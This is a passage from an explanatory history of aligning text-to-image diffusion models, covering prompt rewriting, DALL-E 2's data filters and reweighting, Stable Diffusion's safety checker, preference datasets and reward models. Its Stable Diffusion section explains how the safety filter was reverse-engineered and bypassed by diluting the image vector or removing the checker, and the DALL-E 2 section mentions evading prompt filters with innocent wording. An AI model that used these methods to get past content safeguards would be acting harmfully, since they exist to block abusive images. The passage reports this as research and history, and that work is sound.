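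The training loss is still the squared error in the predicted noise, as *Generative Image as Action Models* (2024) notes. No term in it measures whether the person in the picture has the pose of the stick figure. The model learns to follow the pose only because doing so helps it predict the noise. ControlNet++, one of the successors listed in *Efficient Diffusion Models* (2025), adds this check by requiring pixel-level consistency between the generated picture and the control input. Researchers have come to disagree about whether any of this is alignment or merely a better interface, because they define alignment differently.

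Personalisation teaches a model to draw things that a prompt cannot fully describe, such as one particular dog. DreamBooth (Ruiz et al., 2022) fine-tunes the model on a few photographs of the dog, captioned with a rare word followed by "dog". The user can then ask for that dog on a beach or in a spacesuit. If the model is trained on these photographs alone, it may start to draw the same animal for every prompt that mentions a dog. DreamBooth therefore also trains on pictures of ordinary dogs generated by the original model. Like the reference model in RLHF, these pictures help keep the fine-tuned model close to the original.

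A more general remedy is to improve the captions. Web captions often name the main subject but leave out counts, colours and positions, so a denoiser trained on them learns little about following such details. For DALL-E 3, an image model from OpenAI, Betker and colleagues trained a captioning model in 2023 to write long, literal descriptions, which replaced most of the original captions. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had contractors write better answers to users' prompts, whereas the DALL-E 3 team kept the pictures and improved the captions, which serve as the prompts.

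But users don't write prompts like that. A model trained on detailed paragraphs does worse on a five-word prompt, so a language model first rewrites the user's prompt in the longer style. Kamath and colleagues found that rewriting raised Flux.1-dev from 73.1% to 95.3% on GenEval by human judgment, and from 15.3% to 29.5% on whole prompts in GenEval 2. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image gained less than four points on the first and just over one on the second. Flux improved this much even though one of its text encoders cuts off everything after 77 tokens, probably because the lost endings were mostly about style.

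### What the prompt leaves open

Following a prompt for a picture resembles following instructions in text, but the prompt specifies far less of the result. TIFA's prompts average 10.5 words, while a 512 by 512 colour image consists of 786,432 numbers. A language model also has to fill in what the user left out, such as length and tone, but it can leave most details out of the text, and it can ask the user when a request is unclear. A story can mention a cup without giving its colour, whereas a picture of a cup has to show some colour, some table and some light, whether or not the user cares about them.

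Prompt rewriting adds missing details to the prompt before the denoiser starts. This makes the picture more predictable, but those details come from the rewriter rather than the user. Without rewriting, they depend on the image model's defaults, which can change unintentionally. *DefaultShift* (2026) compared image models with accelerated versions that need fewer denoising steps, and found that the usual colours and backgrounds of objects shifted when the prompt didn't specify them. Naming the colour in the prompt made the shift much smaller. A test of prompt fidelity wouldn't detect the change, because a red cup and a blue cup match the prompt "a cup" equally well.

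## 2022: the first public releases and their filters

Better prompt fidelity can make harm easier, because a model that follows every prompt will also produce an explicit picture of a real person if asked. In 2022, three developers handled this risk differently. OpenAI limited access to DALL-E 2 and added filters, Google did not release Imagen, and Stability AI let anyone download Stable Diffusion. None of these approaches involved human preference training.

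### DALL-E 2 and its training data

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022 with a system card, a document that describes a model's risks and the measures against them. In the card, OpenAI warned of "a wide range of deceptive and otherwise harmful content" and acknowledged that the model overrepresented white-passing people and Western concepts by default.

In February 2022, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in DALL·E 2. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), one of their main suggestions was to start with trusted users only, and about 400 people had access at first. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) reported that users had made over 3 million images by 18 May and that the company would soon admit up to 1,000 more people a week. OpenAI removed the waiting list on 28 September.

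The earliest safeguard was filtering the training data, which consisted of hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company removed violent and sexual images. For each category, staff collected a few hundred positive and negative examples and trained a classifier on them. To reduce false alarms, people then labelled images that the classifier had flagged. To find harmful images it had missed, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data, identified the harmful images these versions often missed, and had people label similar images from the full dataset.

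OpenAI's filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke no rule. For example, if 1% of images are harmful and a filter removes all of them along with 4% of the harmless ones, it removes about 5% of the dataset, and about four in five of the removed images are harmless. OpenAI accepted this loss because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget something it has learned.

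To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, its earlier image model, one on the filtered data and one on the full dataset. The filtered copy produced less explicit and graphic content when prompted for it. It also almost never drew guns for the prompt "military protest", according to an OpenAI caption quoted in *How OpenAI Reduces risks for DALL·E 2* (Bouchard, 2022).

### Fewer women, and a correction

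The filters also skewed the model further towards men, which OpenAI had not expected. Given the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on unfiltered data drew more men than women, but the model trained on filtered data drew men almost exclusively. OpenAI suspected that the filters removed more pictures of women because the dataset showed women in sexualised pictures more often than men, and because the classifiers might themselves be biased. Word counts in the captions supported this, since filtering reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by only 6%.

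These averages are too small to explain the CEO pictures by themselves. If women appeared in 20% of the original pictures of CEOs, removing 14% of the women and 6% of the men would lower the women's share only to 18.6%. The filters may have removed an unusually large share of the female CEOs, or something else in the model may have magnified the difference.

OpenAI corrected the shift by making some of the remaining images count for more in the training loss. Each image $x$ received the weight

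$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

The probabilities come from a second classifier, trained on equal numbers of images from the full and filtered datasets to predict which one each image came from. An image with a 0.8 probability of coming from the full dataset gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

OpenAI illustrates the idea with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. The filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs, so cats make up two-thirds of what is left. To restore the original balance, cats get a weight of 0.5/0.667 = 0.75 and dogs a weight of 0.5/0.333 = 1.5, so each dog counts twice as much as each cat.

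This reweighting works only if the second classifier is imprecise. A perfect classifier would learn the filter's own rule and give every remaining image the same weight, because removing the other images makes all the remaining ones more common by the same factor. OpenAI therefore used a small CLIP model with a simple linear layer on top, so that the classifier could recognise broad categories without reliably predicting which individual images the filter would remove.

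After reweighting, the fall in "woman" was about 1% instead of 14%, and "man" went from a 6% fall to a 1% rise. (OpenAI's sentence gives the two words in the opposite order, so this reading relies on matching the new figures to the old ones.) The correction restored the gender balance of the original data, which was unequal. Microsoft's *Understanding social biases through the text-to-image generation lens* still reports very few women in DALL-E 2's images of chief executives and programmers. OpenAI loosened the broad filters for DALL·E 3, partly to reduce the bias against images of women, as it explains in the *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

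OpenAI also wanted to stop the model from copying its training pictures, which could infringe copyright or expose private photographs. When it tested an earlier model on 50,000 prompts from the training data, it found a few hundred copies. Almost all were simple graphics with many near-duplicates in the dataset, such as the same clock showing different times. OpenAI removed near-duplicates, which cut the dataset by almost a quarter, and found no copies when it repeated the test with a model trained on the remaining pictures. Human raters slightly preferred this model's pictures.

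### Filters on prompts, and a change to them

Other safeguards did not change the model's weights. OpenAI's content policy prohibited violent, adult and political images, among others. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page, the service refused prompts and uploaded images that its filters matched to a violation, and both software and people monitored for misuse. But a prompt filter checks only the request, and users can describe a forbidden image in innocent words. For example, the system card mentions asking for ketchup instead of blood. OpenAI still uses filters of this kind, and its much later *ChatGPT Images 2.0* also checks the finished image before showing it.

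In July 2022 OpenAI changed how DALL·E 2 handled prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. It gives no percentages, but the share of users who said so before the change must have been about 8% or less, since the later share cannot exceed 100%.

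OpenAI said only that the technique worked "at the system level". Researchers noticed that DALL-E 2 seemed to be adding words such as "black" and "female" to prompts, according to a New Scientist report summarised in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 179*. In one test, users asked for a person holding a sign without specifying the text, and some of the signs showed these words. If DALL-E 2 was adding words, the denoiser still associated firefighters with white men and was just given a different prompt. This is prompt rewriting for a social purpose, and like other prompt rewriting it has the drawback that somebody other than the user chooses the details. Google faced that objection far more publicly with Gemini in 2024.

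### Why Google kept Imagen private

Google researchers described a rival model, Imagen, in May 2022 but released neither its code nor a public demo. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022), raters judged whether captions accurately described pictures. Imagen scored 91.4 out of 100, against 91.9 for real photographs, so poor prompt fidelity was not the reason for withholding it.

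Saharia and colleagues were concerned about harassment and misinformation, but they focused mostly on the training data. They trained Imagen on about 460 million image-text pairs from Google's internal datasets and 400 million from LAION-400M, a public dataset gathered from the web. They had filtered only part of this data, and an audit of LAION-400M had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Imagen's text encoder was a language model trained on uncurated web text, so it could add further biases.

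The model also had particular trouble with people. Raters judged Imagen's picture more realistic than a genuine photograph about 39% of the time, and about 44% of the time when the test left out people. A preliminary internal assessment found that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes for professions, but the paper gives no figures. Keeping the model private also prevented outsiders from checking these findings. Saharia and colleagues acknowledged this and said they would look for a way to release the model that balanced outside auditing against the risks of open access.

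### Stable Diffusion's removable checker

By contrast, Stability AI and its partners released Stable Diffusion with open weights in August 2022, so anyone could download the trained network and run it on their own computer. The licence prohibited harmful uses, but users did not have to go through a company that could enforce it.

The software included a safety checker that examined each finished picture. It used CLIP's image network to turn the picture into a vector and compared this with 17 stored vectors for unwanted concepts. Roughly, it blocked a picture $x$ if, for any stored vector $v_i$,

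$$\cos\big(E_{\text{image}}(x),\,v_i\big) > \tau_i,$$

where $\tau_i$ is the threshold for that concept. The user then received a black image.

The developers published the vectors but not the words they encode. Rando, Paleka and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, reverse-engineered the checker and found that it targeted sexual content, ignored violence, and was easy to bypass. One likely weakness is that a single vector represents the whole picture. Suppose an explicit subject alone gives a cosine of 0.25 and the threshold is 0.20. If the picture also contains an unrelated subject that contributes equally to the vector, in a perpendicular direction, the cosine falls to $0.25/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.18$ and the picture passes.

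Users could disable the checker instead of fooling it, because it was a separate program that ran after generation. GovAI's *Preventing AI Misuse* points out that changing a few lines of code is often enough to disable such safeguards. Nobody can reliably oversee what people do with downloaded weights. OpenAI could improve a filter for all its users at once, while Stability AI couldn't alter or recall the copies on other people's computers. But Rando and colleagues could reverse-engineer the checker because it was public, and open weights made Stable Diffusion the usual starting point for research on control, such as ControlNet.

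### The dispute over version 2.0

Users of an open model can simply delete any safeguard that is not built into its weights. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI filtered the training data with a classifier that estimated the probability that an image was unsafe, and discarded images that scored above 0.1. Emad Mostaque, then the company's chief executive, argued that an open model should not be able to draw both children and sexual content.

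Many users were angry. Some called the filtering censorship, and others complained that the model drew people badly and could no longer imitate particular living artists. The last problem probably came from a new text encoder rather than the filtering. Stability AI said it had not removed those artists' work from the data, but it had replaced OpenAI's encoder with one that seems to have learned less about their names.

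The complaint about people was better founded, since Stability AI acknowledged that the filter had greatly reduced the number of people in the dataset. In December it released version 2.1, which it had trained further with the threshold raised to 0.98, so that the filter removed only the images it rated most likely to be explicit. Users could also keep version 1.5, which the company could not withdraw. Many users considered version 2 worse than version 1, although it later scored higher on GenEval.

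### Why text got human feedback and images got filters

Ouyang and colleagues published their work on InstructGPT in March 2022, about a month before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. InstructGPT's raters compared the model's answers, and OpenAI used those comparisons to update the model's weights. For DALL-E 2, people instead labelled training images as violent or sexual so that a classifier could remove such images.

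The DALL·E 2 team knew that human feedback was an alternative. OpenAI listed it among the techniques being applied to reduce bias, and its acknowledgements for the model include Long Ouyang, who was first author on the InstructGPT paper. The explanations below are inferences from how the two systems worked, not reasons that OpenAI gave.

Some of the likely reasons are technical. The probability of an image is hard to compute with a diffusion model, which complicates reinforcement learning, and practical methods appeared only in 2023. DALL-E 2 also used several models in sequence. One produced a CLIP vector from the prompt, and others turned the vector into a picture and enlarged it, so a reward for the finished picture would have had to be divided among them. There was probably also less to gain, because an image model trained on captions, unlike the original GPT-3, already treats its prompt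 as a description of what to produce.

Preference training is also poorly suited to content that should never appear. Suppose a model produces an explicit picture half the time when someone asks for one, such pictures earn 2 less reward than others, and $\beta$ is 0.5. At the exact optimum, training multiplies the odds of an explicit picture by $e^{-4}$, which lowers its probability from 50% to 1.8%. If 3,000 of the first 3 million DALL-E 2 images had come from such requests, about 54 would still have been explicit. Filtering the data and prompts doesn't guarantee that no explicit pictures appear either, but OpenAI could combine both and adjust the prompt filters whenever users found a gap.

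These reasons don't fully account for the choice. OpenAI could have asked raters to pick the best of several pictures and fine-tuned the model on their picks, which doesn't require knowing the probability of an image. Time and competition probably mattered too. Miles Brundage, then head of policy research at OpenAI, told Vox that some researchers were excited to release DALL-E 2 because "others were catching up". Michigan Public (2022) described OpenAI, with Microsoft's financial support, as being in a race with Google, Amazon and Facebook. OpenAI could reuse the filtering method it had developed for GLIDE. Preference training would have needed a new collection of human comparisons between images, as no large public one existed in 2022.

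## 2023: collecting human preferences about images

In February 2023, Lee, Liu and colleagues at Google and the University of California, Berkeley applied the InstructGPT method to images in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*. They collected human judgments of pictures, trained a reward model on them and used its scores to fine-tune Stable Diffusion v1.5. Their 2,700 or so prompts combined an object with a number, a colour, a background or several of these, as in "two green dogs in a city". Labellers marked each picture good or bad based only on whether it matched its prompt. They marked 46.5% of the 27,528 pictures as good, with a share of 70.4% for prompts about colour but only 34.4% for prompts about counts.

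The reward model was a small network on top of CLIP's image and text vectors. It learned to predict the label (1 for good, 0 for bad) by minimising the squared error, so its ideal output is the probability that a labeller would call the picture good. Lee and colleagues also trained it to tell the true prompt from wrong ones. For a good picture of a red dog, they wrote wrong prompts such as "blue dog" and "green dog", and trained the reward model to score the true prompt highest. This teaches it to respond to a change in a single word, which CLIP's own training seldom does. On prompts with unfamiliar objects, the reward model predicted human preferences about 80% of the time.

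They then trained the image model with a reward-weighted loss:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[-r(c,x)\log p_\theta(x|c)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{web}}\big[-\log p_\theta(x|c)\big]$$

The first term is ordinary training on pictures that the original model generated, with each picture weighted by its reward. The second is ordinary training on captioned web images, which keeps the model from drifting too far. The coefficient $\beta$ weights this second term, not a KL penalty. In practice, the denoising loss replaces $-\log p_\theta(x|c)$.

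Suppose 20% of the original model's pictures correctly show three cups and get a reward of 0.9, while the rest get 0.1. The correct pictures then have a total weight of $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$ and the others $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$, so a model that fitted the first term perfectly would draw three cups 69% of the time. If the original model drew three cups 1% of the time, the new one would reach only 8%. If the reward is exactly the probability of a "good" label, the first term trains the model to imitate its original output with the rejected pictures removed.

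Tuning made the images match their prompts better but somewhat reduced their quality. Nine raters compared the tuned and original models on each of 120 prompts, and in half of the comparisons at least seven of them thought the tuned model matched the prompt better. On image quality, at least seven preferred the original in 15% of comparisons and the tuned model in 10%. FID worsened from 13.97 to 16.76, and it reached 26.59 when the researchers trained on the labelled images alone. Some of the tuned model's images had oversaturated colours or duplicated objects, and some prompts gave less varied results. Lee and colleagues attribute these problems partly to the labels, which mainly concerned how well the images matched their prompts.

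They also tried using the reward model without fine-tuning, by generating 16 pictures per prompt with the original model and keeping the four with the highest scores. Compared with four random pictures, at least seven raters preferred the selected ones for prompt fidelity in 46% of comparisons, with no loss of quality. The tuned model did better than this selection on prompt fidelity (20% to 10%) but clearly worse on quality (3% to 20%). Most of the benefit was therefore available from pictures the original model could already make, though selection requires generating four times as many pictures for every request.

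### Asking people what they like

The larger datasets of 2023 recorded which picture people preferred, for whatever reason, rather than judgments that have a right answer, such as whether a picture shows two green dogs.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, inferred preferences from the chat logs of a Discord server where people used Stable Diffusion through a bot. The bot usually returned four pictures, and the user sent one back for refinement, which the researchers counted as a preference for that picture over the others. They fine-tuned CLIP on these choices to produce the Human Preference Score, or HPS. It identified the user's choice 43.5% of the time, compared with about 33% for ordinary CLIP and 26% for guessing. They also used HPS to tune Stable Diffusion, adding the words "Weird image." to the start of low-scoring pictures'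 captions. During generation, they used those words instead of the blank prompt in classifier-free guidance, which pushed the picture away from what the model had learned to associate with them.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired annotators for *ImageReward* through a professional company and gave them a rulebook. The annotators rated each picture on a seven-point scale for its match with the prompt, its quality and their overall satisfaction. They also flagged problems such as distorted bodies, and found body problems in about 21% of pictures. They then ranked four to nine pictures for the same prompt. The rulebook included rules for conflicts between aims. For example, annotators had to rank a less toxic picture above a more toxic one that matched the prompt better.

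In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected judgments from the people who had written the prompts. Their free web app showed the user two pictures and let them choose one or declare a tie. A new picture then replaced the rejected one, and this continued until the user changed the prompt. They trained a reward model, PickScore, on these judgments.

*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) introduced a much larger dataset, HPD v2. It included pictures from nine models as well as real photographs, because earlier datasets consisted mainly of Stable Diffusion's output. Users' prompts were also repetitive (about 15% in one large public collection named the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski), so the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts as plain sentences. Contractors then ranked the pictures for each prompt.

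A ranking shows which picture people preferred, but not why. For RichHF-18K, Liang and colleagues had annotators mark the regions of a picture that looked implausible or did not fit the prompt, and the words of the prompt that the picture missed or misrepresented. According to Liu and colleagues, annotators also gave separate scores for plausibility, prompt fidelity, aesthetics and overall quality. A reward model trained on this data can show where a picture has flaws, but the dataset is far smaller than Pick-a-Pic, HPD v2 or the one used for ImageReward.

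| Dataset | Who judged | Judgments |
|---|---|---|
| HPD v1 | 2,659 Discord users | 25,205 choices of one picture |
| ImageReward | Annotators from a hired company | 136,892 pairs |
| Pick-a-Pic | 4,375 app users | 583,747 pairs in the training set |
| HPD v2 | 57 contractors | 798,090 pairs |
| RichHF-18K | 27 trained annotators | 17,760 detailed annotations |

The counts are not directly comparable. In the HPD v2 training set, one person ranked four pictures for each prompt, and each ranking counts as six pairs. Wu and colleagues report that 34.9% of Pick-a-Pic's examples use a prompt that appears more than 50 times, so many of its examples are near-repeats.

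### How well the scores predict choices

Researchers usually test a reward model by measuring how often it gives the higher score to the picture a person preferred. Liu and colleagues gathered such results from several papers. In the table below, MPS is a reward model trained on MHP, a dataset in which 210 crowd workers compared pictures separately on aesthetics, detail, prompt fidelity and overall quality. The aesthetic score comes from a network that rates how attractive a picture is without seeing the prompt.

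| Scorer | Pick-a-Pic | MHP | HPD v2 | ImageReward data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 60.8 | 63.7 | 71.2 | 54.3 |
| Aesthetic score | 56.8 | 62.9 | 72.6 | 57.4 |
| HPS v1 | 66.7 | 65.5 | 73.1 | 61.2 |
| HPS v2 | 67.4 | 65.5 | 83.3 | 65.7 |
| PickScore | 70.5 | 69.5 | 79.8 | 62.9 |
| ImageReward | 61.1 | 67.5 | 70.6 | 65.1 |
| MPS | – | 74.2 | 83.5 | 67.5 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models do best on the kind of data they were trained on. PickScore leads on Pick-a-Pic and MPS on MHP. This advantage is largest for HPS v2, which scores 83.3% on HPD v2 but is no better than its predecessor on MHP. But MPS slightly outscores HPS v2 on HPD v2, and both outscore ImageReward on ImageReward's own data.

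The scores of 83.3% for HPS v2 and 70.5% for PickScore come from different tests, so the gap doesn't show that HPS v2 is much better. HPD v2 is an easier test, on which even CLIPScore gets 71.2%. Its test set includes pictures from weak older models, which people mostly agree about. Annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the much weaker GLIDE, but only 65.2% of the time when comparing it with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Pick-a-Pic also has ties, for which a scorer can get half a point, so random guessing gets 56.8%. The two scorers' improvements over CLIP, each on its own dataset, are fairly close, at 12.1 points for HPS v2 and 9.7 for PickScore.

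Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's accuracy "superhuman" because human experts got 68.0% on the same test. These experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues, guessing what a stranger had wanted from a short prompt. The test had 500 examples, so the 2.5-point gap is about a dozen examples.

Disagreement between annotators also limits how high a reward model can score. Two of ImageReward's annotators agreed on a pair of pictures 65.3% of the time. If each annotator independently picks the more popular picture with probability $q$, two of them agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, so 65.3% agreement implies that $q$ is about 0.78. A reward model that always picked the more popular picture would then match a single annotator's choice 78% of the time. If some pairs are harder than others, this ceiling is lower. ImageReward's 65.1% is therefore closer to the maximum than it looks,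 though it leaves room for improvement.

### Taste mixed with correctness

People who rate text disagree too, but they can check more of what they judge. A rater can compare a summary with its source, run a piece of code or look up a date. A rater can also check the number of cups in a picture, their colour and the spelling on a sign, but no fact determines which of two sunsets that match the prompt is better. Liu and colleagues describe feedback on images as often sparser and noisier than feedback on text, and as covering realism, style and cultural context at once.

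A single preference score combines how well a picture matches the prompt with how attractive it is. Suppose a prompt asks for three cups, and a picture's reward rises by 1 if it shows the right number and by 1.2 if it is the more attractive of the two. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would then choose a beautiful picture of two cups over a plain picture of three 55% of the time. A reward model that learned these preferences perfectly would give the two-cup picture the higher score, even though the raters could all count correctly.

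People's choices seem to depend heavily on how attractive a picture is. In the table above, the aesthetic score predicts those choices better than CLIPScore on two of the four datasets, even though it doesn't use the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose a more attractive picture than CLIP did, sometimes one less faithful to the prompt. Their users usually preferred pictures made with a guidance scale of 9 to those made with 3, although strong guidance makes FID worse.

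This becomes a problem when the user wants something unattractive. Most people who ask for a portrait want good lighting, so a reward model can predict most choices by favouring bright pictures. If someone asks for a badly lit snapshot or a hideous troll, the same bias lowers the score of a picture that matches the request. Xu and colleagues' rules created a similar conflict. They counted psychological discomfort as a kind of harm and required less toxic pictures to rank above more faithful ones. But one of the prompts they discuss is for a monster peering out of a cave, with "dark lighting" and "horror", and a good picture of that should be uncomfortable to look at.

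The bias persists in newer reward models. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) observed in *AutoRubric-T2I* that standard reward models often overvalue bright lighting, high contrast, sharp detail and people. In their example, they trained an image model against the third version of HPS and prompted it for only a conical chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball. The model added a person, and the image still got a high score. This is one example from researchers with a competing method, and it also involves over-optimisation, which became a larger problem once developers trained harder on these rewards.

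### Whose preferences

The people whose preferences these scores reflect are a small and unusual sample. Liu and colleagues describe the Discord users in the first HPS dataset as a niche group of experienced Stable Diffusion users and note that the Pick-a-Pic users were self-selected. Of the 57 contractors for HPD v2, 50 were under about 35. To be hired, ImageReward's annotators had to agree sufficiently with the researchers on a test. The researchers then built the reward model's test set from the labels of the annotators who agreed with them most. This makes the labels more consistent but also closer to the researchers' own taste.

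*HPSv3* (2025) went further in removing disagreement. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair in its main dataset, and it trained only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. Annotators first had to match the choices of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs. This produced 1.17 million high-agreement comparisons, which provide little information about cases where reasonable people differ.

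Keeping those cases doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the Bradley-Terry model gives each picture the same reward for everyone. Suppose 60% of people prefer a bright version of a scene and 40% prefer a dark one. The model then gives the bright version a reward that is higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. If the reference model draws both versions equally often, exact training under a KL penalty with $\beta = 1$ produces 60% bright pictures. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of a bright picture by about 58 and produces 98% bright pictures, even though 40% of people prefer the dark version.

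*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence about who disagrees in judgments of harm. Its dataset, DIVE, contains ratings from 637 people, balanced across 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Between 20 and 30 of these groups rated each of 1,000 pairs of prompt and picture, on a five-point scale, for harm to themselves and harm to others. The raters disagreed a great deal, with an overall reliability of 0.24, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

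The average differences between groups were real but small. A woman's rating of harm to herself was higher than a man's with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The largest difference between ethnic groups was between Black and white raters, with a probability of 0.57 that the Black rater gave the higher score. For age groups, the largest difference corresponded to a probability of only 0.503. All three differences were smaller when the question was about harm to others. When raters were grouped by both age and ethnicity, only the groups of Black raters under 44 showed noticeably more agreement among their members than with outsiders that held up after a correction for multiple tests.

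Even small differences between groups of raters change some verdicts. Rastogi and colleagues simulated ordinary safety evaluations, which average about five ratings per picture. Of the 450 pictures in the "bias" category, panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that panels of everyone else passed. Raters trained in safety policy and two automatic classifiers also missed many of the bias cases that the diverse pool considered harmful, though the policy raters did better on explicit and violent pictures. The study has no demographic data on the policy raters, so it cannot separate the effect of their training from that of their background. The researchers also chose pictures that earlier raters had disagreed about, so disagreement about ordinary pictures is probably lower.

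These results support recruiting varied raters, but give less support to building one reward model per demographic group, since so much of the disagreement lies within groups. Another option is to model individuals. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits rewards to the 631 most active Pick-a-Pic users and tests each on 50 of that user's choices. This approach needs a long history of choices, which a new user doesn't have.

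### From one score to written rules

Newer reward models start from a vision-language model instead of CLIP. A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. HPSv3 and a rival, UnifiedReward, are both fine-tuned from a seven-billion-parameter model of this kind. They still return a single number with no explanation.

Kao and colleagues replace that number with a list of written rules, or rubrics. They give a vision-language model 256 pairs of pictures with the human choice for each, and it explains the choices and turns its explanations into general rules. A judge, which is also a vision-language model, then checks every picture $x$ against every rule $g_j$. The reward is a weighted sum of the judge's probabilities of answering "yes":

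$$s(c,x) = \sum_{j} w_j\,P(\text{yes} \mid g_j, c, x)$$

The method sets the weights by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the human choices, with a penalty on the total size of the weights. The penalty drives the weights of redundant rules to zero, and the method drops those rules. It then writes new rules to explain the pairs that the remaining rules still mispredict, and repeats the fit.

Suppose a prompt asks for three cups, and the rule "every requested object is present in the right number" has weight 2 while "the lighting is attractive" has weight 0.5. An image of three plain cups might satisfy these rules with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, for a score of 2.05. An image of two beautiful cups might satisfy them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.9, for a score of 0.85. Anyone who disagrees with the higher score for the plain image can see which rule was responsible. A developer could also remove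 the lighting rule when the prompt asks for a dark picture, although the published method uses the same rules and weights for every prompt.

Kao and colleagues tested their method on MMRB2, a 2025 benchmark that none of the reward models had trained on:

| Scorer | Accuracy on MMRB2 |
|---|---|
| ImageReward | 53.0 |
| HPS v2 | 54.6 |
| PickScore | 57.4 |
| HPSv3 | 59.4 |
| UnifiedReward | 59.8 |
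| Rubrics, small judge (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 62.5 |
| Rubrics, large judge (Gemini 3 Flash) | 71.4 |

The reward models from 2023 do little better than chance here, much as GenEval's detector fell behind newer image models. The rubrics do better, but the strength of the judge matters more. Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.8% when the researchers simply asked it which of two pictures was better, and the rubrics added 0.6 points. They helped the small judge more, raising its score from 59.4% to 62.5%. But on its own test data, HPSv3 beat the small judge with rubrics, 74.0% to 63.9%.

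The method also depends on more data than the 256 pairs, because the researchers used an existing reward model to help choose informative ones. The rules still summarise the same people's choices. If those people liked bright pictures, one of the rules may well be to prefer good lighting.

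## 2023 to 2024: training the image model on those preferences

By early 2023, researchers had reward models that could score a picture. But RLHF and DPO also use the probability that the model assigns to its own output, and this is where image models differ most from language models. For a language model, that probability is just the product of the token probabilities, so an answer made of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.18.

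A single denoising step has a known probability too. Because the sampler adds fresh Gaussian noise of size $\sigma_t$ to an average next image, $\mu_\theta$, the next image follows a normal distribution around $\mu_\theta$. Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of one path from pure noise to a picture. But many paths lead to the same picture, and the picture's probability is the total over all of them:

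$$p_\theta(x_0|c) = \int p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)\;dx_1\cdots dx_T$$

If a picture could arise through only two intermediate images, with path probabilities of 0.3 × 0.2 and 0.7 × 0.1, its total probability would be 0.06 + 0.07 = 0.13. Stable Diffusion's latent for a 512 by 512 picture contains 16,384 numbers, and generation usually takes about 50 steps, so adding up all the paths is infeasible. A sampler that adds no fresh noise allows the probability to be calculated numerically, but the calculation is too slow to repeat throughout training. Lee and colleagues had simply used the denoising loss in place of the log-probability, while the methods of 2023 and 2024 dealt with the problem more carefully.

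### Denoising as a series of decisions

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, used the probability of each step and never calculated the probability of the finished picture. Their method, denoising diffusion policy optimization or DDPO, treats generation as a series of decisions. At each step the state consists of the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the decision is the next noisy image. The reward is zero until the picture is finished. To increase the average reward $J$, training follows the policy gradient

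$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[r(c,x_0)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)\right]$$

In words, if a path ended in a good picture, make every step on it more probable.

For example, the model's average for the next value of one number in the latent might be 0.50, with $\sigma_t = 0.1$, and fresh noise might move the number to 0.58. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the average is then $(0.58-0.50)/0.1^2 = 8$, so raising the average would make this step more likely to recur. If the model has drawn four pictures for "three red cups" and only one is correct, that picture gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. DDPO normalises rewards, and this example uses only the part that subtracts the mean, which leaves 0.75 for the correct picture and −0.25 for the others. Training pushes the average up with a strength of 0.75 × 8 = 6 if the step belongs to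 the correct picture, and down with a strength of 0.25 × 8 = 2 if it belongs to a wrong one.

Every step on a path gets the same credit, whether it placed the third cup or only changed the grain of the table. The updates from irrelevant steps roughly cancel over many pictures, but needing so many pictures makes the method slow. Its advantage is that the reward can be anything that yields a number, even if it has no usable derivative. The basic version also needs new pictures after every update. A second version reuses each batch for several updates. It multiplies each step's term by the ratio of the step's new probability to its old one, and clips this ratio to limit how far one batch can move the model.

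Black and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 with several rewards. One was the size of the picture as a JPEG file, which no prompt can control because captions seldom mention file size. Trained to make files small, the model removed backgrounds and smoothed what was left. Trained on an aesthetic score with the names of 45 common animals as prompts, it turned from naturalistic pictures to artistic drawings. On both tasks, and on making files large, DDPO reached higher rewards than repeated rounds of the reward-weighted training that Lee and colleagues had used once. (The first published aesthetic results came from faulty code. In a corrected run, DDPO reached 7.4 on the ten-point scale after 50,000 scored pictures.)

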